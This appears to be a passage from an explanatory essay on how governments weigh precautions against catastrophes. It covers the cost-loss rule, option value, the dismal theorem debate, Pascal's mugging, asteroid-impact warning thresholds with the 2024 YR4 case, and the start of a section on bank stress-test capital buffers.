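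The same reasoning applies to precautions. In the $1 billion example, suppose there is a 0.4% chance that the danger is real, which is twice the threshold. Acting now has an expected benefit of $2 billion and an expected net gain of $1 billion. Now suppose that a study will show within a year whether the danger is real. A government that waits for the study will probably never have to spend the money. If the delay does no harm, the expected gain from waiting is 0.4% of $499 billion, or almost $2 billion, so the option to wait is worth nearly $1 billion.

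Delay usually does some harm, though, because the catastrophe may strike first or the precaution may work less well if it starts late. Let *s* be the share of the precaution's benefit that a year's delay would destroy. Acting now is better than waiting for the study if

*s* × *p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the average loss from starting late, and the right side is the average saving from not spending on a danger that turns out not to exist. The probability needed to justify acting at once is still 0.2% if the delay would destroy all of the benefit, but it rises to about 2% if the delay would destroy 10% and to about 17% if it would destroy 1%.

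The formula assumes that the study will settle the question. If there is only a 20% chance that it will, the saving from waiting is a fifth as large, and the 2% threshold falls to about 0.4%. If there is no chance, waiting saves nothing. As the OECD chapter puts it, when ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". This seriously weakens the case for waiting for more evidence about a catastrophe that has no precursors, because another quiet year would not show whether the danger is real. Waiting for the result of a particular experiment is much easier to defend, because its supporters can say when the evidence will arrive and which results would change the decision.

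### Which mistakes are harder to undo

Option value can favour either acting now or waiting. Pindyck describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to delay. A wilderness may never recover once it is paved, which is a reason to protect it now and keep the choice open. Both effects depend on uncertainty. If everyone knew the future costs and benefits of paving the wilderness, they could decide by comparing them, and nobody would later regret the decision.

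Almost anyone can call a loss irreversible because, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards. It is more useful to compare how much it would cost to undo each mistake and how long that would take. A government can lift a ban on an experiment within months, although the researchers may have moved on, but it can't recall a microbe that has spread around the world.

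Climate policy is the case economists have studied most, and Pindyck found no clear answer there. Several models that left out catastrophes, including Pindyck's own, suggested moving slowly, because spending on emissions cuts was harder to reverse than a few years' delay. Models that included a catastrophe could support earlier and stricter cuts, but only if emissions strongly affected its likelihood. In one of them, by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe whose probability did not depend on pollution (*e* = 0 in the cost-loss rule) was a reason to pollute more, since everyone would die at some point regardless. Pindyck adds that the models more or less assumed their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.

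Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value favoured more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average for the improvement. Neither study involved a catastrophe. A general appeal to option value is not enough to show that delay is wise, which requires estimates of *s* and the chance of learning something in the case at hand.

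### Why a cheap first step needs less evidence

A government also has options between the full precaution and doing nothing. Suppose the probability of danger in the running example is 0.05%. The full precaution would cost $1 billion for an expected benefit of $250 million, so it fails the test. Now suppose a $50 million monitoring program would have an 80% chance of detecting a real danger in time and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm if there was none. The government would take the full precaution only after an alarm.

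There is a 0.04% chance that the danger is real and the program detects it, and in that case the precaution is worth $499 billion after its cost. The expected benefit is therefore about $200 million. False alarms would waste about $10 million on average. After paying for the program, the government is about $140 million better off on average. Monitoring is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 0.015%, which is less than a tenth of the threshold for the full measure.

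A first step, such as designing a vaccine factory or agreeing in advance who has the power to close an airport, can also reduce the share of the benefit lost by starting later. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends this approach for irreversible harms whose size and likelihood are unknown. He argues that regulators should buy an "option" to prevent the harm later, much as an investor pays a small sum for the right to buy shares at a fixed price.

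The step is worth its cost only if the result could change what happens next. If the government would not spend the $1 billion even after an alarm, or would spend it whatever the monitors found, the program has no value as a source of evidence. Some first steps are themselves dangerous, such as making a dangerous microbe to study it. Opponents may also fear that a small program will create a lobby for a large one. Writing down beforehand which results would end the program and which would trigger the next stage can partly address that fear.

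### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a value for *p*, but for many catastrophes there is only a range of guesses. One option is to average them. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 0.01% and another at 1%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability to use is the ordinary average, about 0.5%, which is above the 0.2% needed to justify the $1 billion precaution. But some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, which is 0.1% and too low to justify it.

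The ordinary average fits the cost-loss rule better, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability, but the highest guess dominates it. In this example the more worried expert's guess accounts for 99% of the average, so anyone who adds a large guess can largely determine the result. Critics of published probabilities for an AI catastrophe object that the numbers are too poorly supported for such averages to mean much. A range can still be useful without an average. If the guesses run from 1% to 10%, they are all above the 0.2% threshold, so the experts can agree to take the precaution even if they disagree about the probability.

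A second response is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, and it is most attractive when the worst outcome is intolerable and avoiding it costs little. The main objection is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Under maximin, a government should pay almost $1 trillion to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a $1 trillion loss. Maximin also gives strange results when a precaution offers only partial protection, as in the running example, where it halves the probability of the catastrophe. The worst outcome is a $1 trillion loss if the government does nothing and a loss of $1 trillion plus the $1 billion spent on the precaution if it acts, so strict maximin rejects the precaution however likely the catastrophe is.

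A third response is the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002) considers this version sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle*, and the cost-loss rule already implies it, since that rule doesn't require certainty. Strong versions would forbid anything that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objects that this leads to paralysis, because the precaution might cause serious harm too and would then also be forbidden.

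In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for precautions against worst-case scenarios whenever catastrophic outcomes are possible, for three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Second, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Third, *risk*, where people know the probabilities, differs from *uncertainty*, where they do not. The first two reasons describe common mistakes in applying the cost-loss rule, and only the third is a reason to use a different rule.

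The main objections to this principle are that it needs a minimum level of plausibility, since a catastrophe is "possible" in almost any activity, and that it does not determine how much to spend. Similarly, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI even though scientists do not agree on its probability. If they are right, states may not wait for certainty, but the obligation alone does not determine whether they should choose a cheap reporting requirement or a costly ban.

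Sometimes people cannot even list the disasters whose probabilities they need to estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main obstacle to analysing the risks of advanced AI. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The exercise produced estimates of the loss, *L*, but not of the probability, *p*. Underwriters would have to use judgment to estimate *p*, so the method may produce a longer and better list of dangers without much narrowing the range of estimates for each.

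### When the possible loss has no clear limit

So far, the cost-loss rule has counted losses in dollars. But a dollar matters more to people who have few left, so the rule understates the harm of a loss that takes most of what a society has. Economists measure this effect with a coefficient of *risk aversion*, written here as *α*. If *α* is 2, a plausible value according to many studies, a loss that leaves people with half their consumption counts for twice its dollar value, and one that leaves them with 1% counts for a hundred times as much as its dollar value.

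Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the risk of catastrophe can dominate the whole calculation. Under certain assumptions, there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

The argument starts by assuming that future economic growth follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from past data. The true curve may be wider than the estimate, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely, an effect statisticians call a *fat tail*. On a bell curve of known width, an outcome six standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width) below the average has a probability of about one in a billion. If people have had to estimate the width from ten observations, the probability is about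 1 in 15,000.

The probability falls more and more slowly farther out along a fat tail, while each equal step toward disaster cuts consumption by the same proportion and so multiplies the value of a remaining dollar. Eventually that value rises faster than the probability falls, and the total grows without limit. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to keep the total finite.

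To avoid concluding that society should spend everything it has on climate change, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on how much society would give up to reduce the chance of its own end. How much it should spend then depends on the floor. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization. If society values its survival at 100 times its present consumption, which is roughly how individuals value their own lives, Weitzman's formula implies that it should pay up to 33% of its consumption to remove the danger. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, the formula gives 83%. Nobody knows which figure is right, so Weitzman put the burden of proof on economists who leave the tail out of their calculations.

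Nordhaus first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many uncertain situations. He developed the case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). The theorem holds only if the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that weighed harm this way would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting the Earth, which no real society would do.

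The tail also has to be very fat for the total to be infinite. Suppose the chance of falling below a given level of consumption shrinks eightfold each time that level halves. If *α* is 2, the value of a remaining dollar rises fourfold with each halving, so each halving adds half as much to the total as the one before, and the total is finite. If *α* is 4, the value of a dollar rises sixteenfold, so each halving adds twice as much as the one before, and the total is infinite. Nordhaus examined the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person had fallen by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. The tail was fat, but not fat enough to make the total infinite at normal levels of risk aversion.

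These records are weak evidence about an unprecedented global catastrophe. When one country's economy collapsed, others could still trade with it and send help. Weitzman's central point was that we can learn little from experience about events far outside it.

Nordhaus also argued that ice cores put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered this kind of argument by saying that even if the warming has a limit, the damage it could do is limited only by the value of civilization. He conceded that Nordhaus had a valid point about how to combine different studies of warming, but thought the chance of extreme warming would remain disturbing after any correction.

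Nordhaus's case against the infinite result is convincing because that result comes from assumptions about preferences that hardly anyone holds. But without the infinity, the answer still depends heavily on the choice of a floor or cutoff, and Nordhaus's reply does not solve that problem.

Two of Nordhaus's points are useful whichever side is right. First, the theorem contains no policies. If no available measure can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect the decision. Second, planners can check whether the tail matters by changing the cutoff. A city that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban buildings within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the calculation for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000. If the distance soon stops growing, they can safely ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the distance they settle on is determined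 by the cutoff they chose.

### Pascal's mugging and the limits people propose

The asteroid with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of impact resembles a problem that philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, named by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a fabulous reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the expected value of handing over the wallet favourable. The threshold in the cost-loss rule, *C* / (*e* × *L*), likewise falls toward zero as *L* grows, so whoever describes the largest imaginable catastrophe could claim the whole budget with no evidence beyond the story.

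The objection is strong when the case for action depends on a probability so small that nobody could distinguish it from one a thousand times smaller. Many warnings about catastrophe do not depend on probabilities that small. A 0.2% threshold is 1 in 500, and homeowners insure against fires that are about as unlikely in any one year.

The simplest limit is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. Weitzman considers such cutoffs arbitrary, and they are easy to manipulate. A risk of one in a million per day is at the cutoff, but over a year it comes to about 1 in 2,700. A thousand separate risks could each be below the cutoff but total nearly 1 in 1,000.

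Another limit is to cap the loss, treating the end of civilization as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as Nordhaus suggests. This keeps the threshold above zero. But someone has to choose the cap, and the results are as sensitive to that choice as Weitzman's 33% and 83%. The cap also means that a catastrophe ten times worse than one that already reaches it counts the same.

Some philosophers would instead give a claim a lower starting probability the higher its stakes, so that a promise or threat a thousand times larger starts out a thousand times less likely. That gives people a reason to refuse the mugger, who has no evidence, but it could also lead them to dismiss a real discovery. An astronomer should not need better observations to show that a very large asteroid is on a collision course than to show that a small one is.

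A government can also compare the chance that an action prevents a catastrophe with the chance that it causes one. If nobody can say why the first is larger, the two tiny probabilities roughly cancel, as with the dropped pencil. This test requires supporters of a precaution to describe a mechanism, so it gives no protection against dangers whose mechanism nobody has yet thought of.

Finally, a government can limit what it spends, whatever the calculation recommends. As a rough benchmark, Weitzman suggests the 3% or so of national income that the United States was already spending on a clean environment. A limit prevents any single scenario from taking the whole budget and forces supporters of different precautions to compete on evidence. But a rigid limit would also stop a government from spending 10% of national income to deflect an asteroid that really was on its way, so it needs an exception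 for dangers backed by strong evidence.

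## Acting on a calculated probability: asteroid defense

Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, so governments can agree beforehand on how high that chance must be before they act. They did this in 2017 through two bodies that the United Nations had endorsed in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) collects observations and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, advises on whether to send a spacecraft and what it should do.

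### Three actions and their thresholds

The agreed criteria appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, where NEO stands for near-Earth object.

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Governments start planning on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
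| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1% threshold for a warning was a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and warning them too late to act. The agencies also thought the public and governments could understand the figure, and that an occasional alert would show the network was working. They set the minimum size at 10 metres because most larger objects could have some effect at ground level.

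Planning on the ground starts at a higher probability. Emergency planners need to know the *risk corridor*, the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land, and the agencies judged that it could be worked out once the chance of impact reached 10%. They set the size limit fairly low because of the asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk in 2013. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's planetary defense office, reports that this asteroid damaged more than 7,200 buildings, although it was only about 18 metres across. Taken literally, the limit is still slightly too high, because an asteroid of that size would be just under it.

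Planning for space missions starts at a tenth of the impact probability required for planning on the ground. A mission takes much longer to prepare than an evacuation, so starting late would reduce its benefit more. With decades of warning, agencies could first send a spacecraft to study the asteroid and perhaps leave a radio transponder on it to track it much more precisely. Planning also costs little compared with a launch.

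The size limits are approximate because telescopes measure brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. For the 50-metre limit, the agencies chose the brightness of a 50-metre asteroid that reflects only 3% of the sunlight it receives. An equally bright asteroid that reflected 15% would be about 22 metres across, so the rule errs toward planning missions against some objects that are too small to need them.

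### How astronomers calculate the chance of impact

An observatory records where an asteroid appears against the stars. Every measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the observations. Computers project these orbits forward to the date of a possible impact. The predicted positions usually form a long, thin region, because a tiny error in the asteroid's orbital period grows into a large error in how far along its path it will be. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, with more weight given to orbits that fit the observations better.

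Suppose the possible positions form a line 1,000,000 km long, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide and lies on the line, so the chance of impact is 13,000/1,000,000, or 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 420,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 13,000/420,000, or 3.1%. More observations shorten the line again, and this time the Earth is outside it, so the chance falls to zero. The asteroid's path never changed. (The full calculation also allows for the Earth's gravity, which pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss.)

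Astronomers can expect a probability to rise at the next update without having a reason to raise it now. Suppose each set of observations removes a tenth of the line. There is a nine in ten chance that the Earth stays on the line and the probability rises by a ninth, and a one in ten chance that the Earth is on the removed part and the probability drops to zero. The average of these outcomes is the probability the astronomers started with. Each update will therefore most likely raise the probability slightly, even though the most likely final result is zero.

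This also shows how many false alarms to expect. If the calculations are sound, an asteroid with a 1.3% chance of impact has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10%, and roughly one in ten of those that reach 10% will hit. Officials who act at 1% should expect about 99 false alarms for each impact. According to Borzych, only two asteroids large enough to cause serious damage have reached a 1% chance of impact in 25 years. Apophis peaked at 2.7% in 2004, and 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%. If those figures were right, there was a 94% chance that both would miss.

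### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use two scales to compare threats. The *Torino scale*, meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of impact with the damage it would do. Level 0 covers objects that do not deserve attention because they are too small or too unlikely to hit. Asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year, and usually drop back to 0 after more observations. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. An object at this level merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

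Specialists use the *Palermo scale*, which compares an asteroid with the background risk from all objects of at least the same energy:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [P / (f × T)]

Here P is the chance of impact, T is the number of years until then, and f is the average number of impacts a year that release at least as much energy. The estimate for f is 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background, and −2 means it is a hundredth as threatening.

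Kofler's *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard* puts the impact energy of 2024 YR4 at 2 to 30 megatons. At 8 megatons, f is about 0.0057 a year, which gives a background chance of about 4.5% over the 7.8 years from the peak to December 2032. The asteroid's 3.1% was about 70% of that, a Palermo value of about −0.2. By this rough formula, all the other asteroids of that energy together posed slightly more danger than 2024 YR4 did. Agencies still had reason to pay attention to 2024 YR4, because they can send a spacecraft to a particular asteroid, while a background average gives them no target.

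Most entries on the lists of possible impactors are far below this. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counts 2,221 objects with some chance of impact. It highlights one new entry, 2026 WM3, for its moderately high rating of −3.5, or about 1/3,000 of the background risk.

### What happened with 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed closest to Earth and began to fade. The first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino scale within days, and observatories kept measuring its position.

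A good radar measurement might have ended the alarm that week instead of two months later. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid until 29 December, but NASA had not yet confirmed the asteroid's rating and the radar's operators were away for the holidays. The larger Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have observed it for a few days longer. Lance Benner, a radar specialist whom Borzych interviewed, thought that Arecibo's observations would probably have removed the asteroid from the risk list.

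The estimated chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the asteroid moved to level 3 on the Torino scale. Two days later IAWN issued its first formal warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a 1.3% chance of impact, a size of 40 to 90 metres and possible blast damage up to 50 km away. The risk corridor ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. IAWN added that the chance might rise to a few tens of percent by April, when the asteroid would become too faint to see from the ground, but would more likely fall below 1%. On 30 January the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed the warning to all member states.

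The asteroid had now passed SMPAG's probability threshold, though it was unclear whether it was over 50 metres across. SMPAG met on 31 January and 5 February, and decided both times not to plan a mission yet. According to its home page, *Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, it would decide around the end of April, or earlier if the threat grew. Borzych describes the thresholds as guidance and explains that the members expected to lose little time by waiting. In practice, they went beyond the written standard by requiring the chance of impact to remain high after telescopes had gathered all the data they could.

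Waiting was reasonable because new measurements arrived every few days and everyone knew when they would stop. But the delay might have mattered if the asteroid had been on course to hit. NASA engineers later calculated that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that agencies cannot yet prepare such a mission that fast, and waiting three months would have left them even less time.

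NASA and ESA also considered using Lucy, a spacecraft bound for other asteroids, to observe 2024 YR4. This might have made the asteroid's predicted position ten times more precise, but at considerable cost and some risk to Lucy's mission. Ground telescopes could probably achieve the same precision within a month, so the agencies did not pursue the idea.

On 4 February IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. None of these had happened by 18 February, when the estimate peaked. NASA's centre calculated 3.1%, ESA's 2.8% and NEODyS in Italy 2.3%. The centres handled the observations somewhat differently, but the differences between their estimates didn't affect the response because all three were between 1% and 10%.

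The estimate fell below 1% on 20 February, and IAWN sent its all-clear four days later, when it was 0.004%. Governments had not started formal planning on the ground because the chance of impact had never come near 10%. Some teams had studied possible missions and damage on their own initiative. On 8 March, the orbit specialists formally ruled out an impact with the Earth, according to *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025).

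By then the shrinking line of possible positions had moved off the Earth but still included the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact reached 3.8% in the spring and 4.3% by June. No agreed threshold applied, because the criteria cover only impacts on the Earth. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) argued for broadening them because debris from the Moon could endanger satellites and astronauts. The impact would statistically have been the largest on the Moon in about 5,000 years.

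Most astronomers expected not to see the asteroid again until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for older images of the asteroid, judged that too late to prepare a mission to redirect it. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found it with the James Webb Space Telescope during two short opportunities in February 2026. They reduced the uncertainty in its position by a factor of 14, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). The asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon, give or take 800 km.

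### Explaining a number that keeps changing

Journalists often asked why the chance of impact kept rising. On 6 February, when the chance was 1.8%, ESA told the public to expect it to rise further and then fall. Detlef Koschny, SMPAG's chair, gave Scientific American much the same explanation. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defense office, reminded CBS News that with a 3% chance of impact, there was still a 97% chance that the asteroid would miss.

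The astronomer Richard Binzel accepted that a changing figure "might seem confusing or worrying", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Chance of asteroid strike in 2032 drops sharply after record setting rise*. The early explanations were useful because someone who heard on 6 February that the number would probably go up had less reason to panic when it did, or to suspect that astronomers were hiding something.

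Maps caused more trouble. NASA did not want to point to specific places while the chance was so low, and asked some other organizations not to publish the corridor. But the IAWN notice had already described it in words. An amateur then posted a fairly accurate map, and a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that were not on the original. Smaller papers copied the mistake. An official map with a clear explanation might have prevented this, though it would also have drawn attention to places the asteroid would almost certainly miss.

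Borzych considered the public communication largely a success because most coverage was accurate and few articles were sensational. That judgment comes from inside the agency and rests on what news outlets published, which is weak evidence of what readers understood. Borzych was more critical of the preparations. Participants in exercises had traditionally started planning a response at Torino level 1, which proved far too early in a real case. Borzych recommended changing the exercises to match what the agencies actually did.

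### Paying to search

An undiscovered asteroid cannot reach any of these thresholds, so the case for a survey depends on averages: how many asteroids of each size there are, how often they hit Earth and how much damage they do. Scientists estimate these from craters, past impacts and the asteroids they have already found.

A survey can greatly reduce the estimated risk of an impact even if every asteroid it finds turns out to be harmless. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century. The remaining danger from asteroids of this size therefore comes almost entirely from the few they have not found.

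Congress and NASA acted on these averages only after they had seen an impact. In July 1994, more than 20 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and some left dark marks about as large as the Earth. The impacts added little evidence about how often comets hit the Earth, but they made the danger easy to picture. That week, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search for large objects. In 1998, at Congress's direction, NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, and it reached that goal a few years late.

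In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres, which are big enough to devastate a region, by the end of 2020. Congress didn't provide enough money to reach that target, and NASA missed the deadline. More than half of these asteroids are still undiscovered.

Chelyabinsk probably helped, but much of the progress began before it. NASA's budget for finding and tracking near-Earth objects rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012, partly because the government wanted to find an asteroid that astronauts could visit. After the explosion, it doubled to $40 million in 2014. The UN working group that recommended setting up IAWN and SMPAG did so in the same month as the explosion, but it had been working on the proposals for years.

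Even after Chelyabinsk, the search for asteroids could lose out to other projects. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the next year's funding for the infrared telescope NEO Surveyor by about three quarters, and delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA has since committed to launching it by June 2028 and is aiming for September 2027 at the earliest. In October 2026 NASA (2026) reported that the telescope's sunshade was ready while work on the rest of the mission continued.

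NEO Surveyor will look for heat, so it should find asteroids that reflect little light. It will also see some asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun, which NASA's *NEO Surveyor* lists among the threats that ground-based telescopes could miss. Ryan Park, who manages NASA's orbit centre, told Borzych that the new telescope would probably have found 2024 YR4 a month or two earlier. That would have left plenty of time for radar observations.

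NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Some experts expect an asteroid to reach Torino level 1 every month as a result, although better data may also settle each case faster. The public could hear more alarms while the danger stays the same. Agencies may eventually need to raise the thresholds for attention, or at least explain why warnings have become more common.

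### What evidence a deflection would need

There is no agreed probability at which to launch a deflection mission. The 2017 criteria cover only when to start planning one, and SMPAG can only advise the governments that would have to pay for it.

Governments now have some evidence that deflection works. NASA's 2022 collision test, DART, cut the time that Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid, takes to circle a larger one by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The European spacecraft Hera arrived in November 2026 and found a crater as wide as Dimorphos, with other areas apparently untouched. Hera's measurements should help engineers predict the effect of a collision on other asteroids, but one test does not show how an asteroid with a different structure would respond.

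Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second moves it about 1,000 km from where it would otherwise have been for each year before the encounter. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about a quarter of a centimetre per second. A 60-metre asteroid has roughly a sixteenth of Dimorphos's mass, so the same push would change its speed by about 4 centimetres per second, if it held together. Moving it 20,000 km would then take about five years.

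A push of 20,000 km would have been almost useless against an asteroid like 2024 YR4 when its calculated chance of impact peaked at 3.1%. Its possible positions formed a line 420,000 km long. The push would have moved the whole line by 20,000 km, and the Earth would probably still have been on it. About as many paths would have changed from misses to hits as from hits to misses, so the chance of impact would have stayed at 3.1%. Under the cost-loss rule, a mission that removes none of the risk is not worth launching at any price.

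If better tracking had shortened the line to 26,000 km, with the Earth at its centre, the chance of impact would be 50%, and the same push would move the entire line clear of the Earth. Before attempting a deflection, governments therefore need to know the orbit precisely, in addition to having a high probability of impact. They would also need to know the asteroid's mass and structure, because too weak a push could move the impact from one country to another, and too strong a push could break the asteroid into several dangerous pieces.

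A reconnaissance mission can therefore make sense at a much lower probability of impact than a deflection mission. It would make the asteroid's orbit and mass more certain, and it would still be useful if the asteroid turned out to be harmless or if governments chose evacuation. Barbee favours preparing spacecraft that could study an asteroid and then hit it if necessary. If an asteroid had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact, waiting years for the next observations could leave too little time for a second mission.

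### Asteroids that arrive unseen

None of this would have helped Chelyabinsk, because the asteroid approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot observe. On the same day, astronomers were tracking a different asteroid, 2012 DA14, and had correctly calculated that it would pass close to the Earth and miss. That calculation gave them no information about the Chelyabinsk asteroid, which they had not found.

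There are probably millions of near-Earth asteroids the size of the one that hit Chelyabinsk in 2013, but astronomers know of only about 43,000 near-Earth asteroids of any size. They had only just discovered 2026 WZ4, which is about as large as the Chelyabinsk asteroid, when ESA's December newsletter announced that it would pass at about half the distance to the Moon that month. ESA hopes to launch NEOMIR, a space telescope that will watch the sky near the Sun, in the 2030s. ESA says the telescope could have detected the Chelyabinsk asteroid several days before it arrived. Even a warning that short would have helped, because shattered windows caused most of the injuries.

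## Acting on a scenario with no probability attached: bank stress tests

Bank supervisors cannot calculate the probability of the next financial crisis the way astronomers can for an asteroid impact, so they use a standard that does not require one. They describe a severe recession and require each large bank to hold enough capital to survive it. Supervisors do not have to show that the recession is coming, and a bank that thinks it unlikely must hold the capital anyway.

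The United States adopted this approach after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to run a *stress test* on the largest banks every year. Most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets take the test every other year. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank needs.

### From a scenario to a capital requirement

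The test starts with a scenario that lists values for 28 economic variables, such as unemployment and house prices, in each quarter of an imaginary recession. Banks supply data on their loans and investments. Federal Reserve staff feed the data and the scenario into their own models to project each bank's losses, revenues and expenses (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock, and some must absorb the default of the firm that owes them most.

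The main result is a capital ratio. The numerator is *common equity tier 1* capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and past profits. The denominator is *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero.

Consider a bank with $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.0%. In the imaginary recession it loses $45 billion on loans and trading but earns $27.5 billion from its other business, after expenses. Its capital falls by $17.5 billion to $42.5 billion, and its ratio falls to 8.5%. The formula for the *stress capital buffer* appears in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025):

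stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends are also a percentage of risk-weighted assets. If the bank plans to pay $3 billion, or 0.6%, the calculation is as follows.

| | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Fall in the ratio (12.0% − 8.5%) | 3.5% |
| Planned dividends | 0.6% |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.1% |
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5% |
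| Total requirement | 8.6% |

If the bank entered the recession with exactly 8.6%, lost 3.5 points and paid its dividends, it would still have the 4.5% minimum at the worst moment. This bank has 12.0%, so it passes easily. If its ratio dropped below 8.6%, the Federal Reserve would restrict its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The buffer can't be smaller than 2.5%, however well a bank does in the test, and the largest banks must also hold extra capital as a surcharge.

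In September 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to average the results of a bank's last two annual tests, starting in 2028. Suppose a bank's ratio falls by 3.5 points in one year's test and by 1.5 points in the next. Under the current formula, its buffer would drop from 4.1% to the 2.5% floor. With averaging, the buffer in the second year would be 3.1%, which is the average fall of 2.5 points plus the dividends. Averaging will make the buffer easier for banks to plan for, but it also slows increases. If the two results came in the opposite order, the buffer in the second year would still be 3.1%, compared with 4.1% under the current formula.

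### How severe the recession has to be

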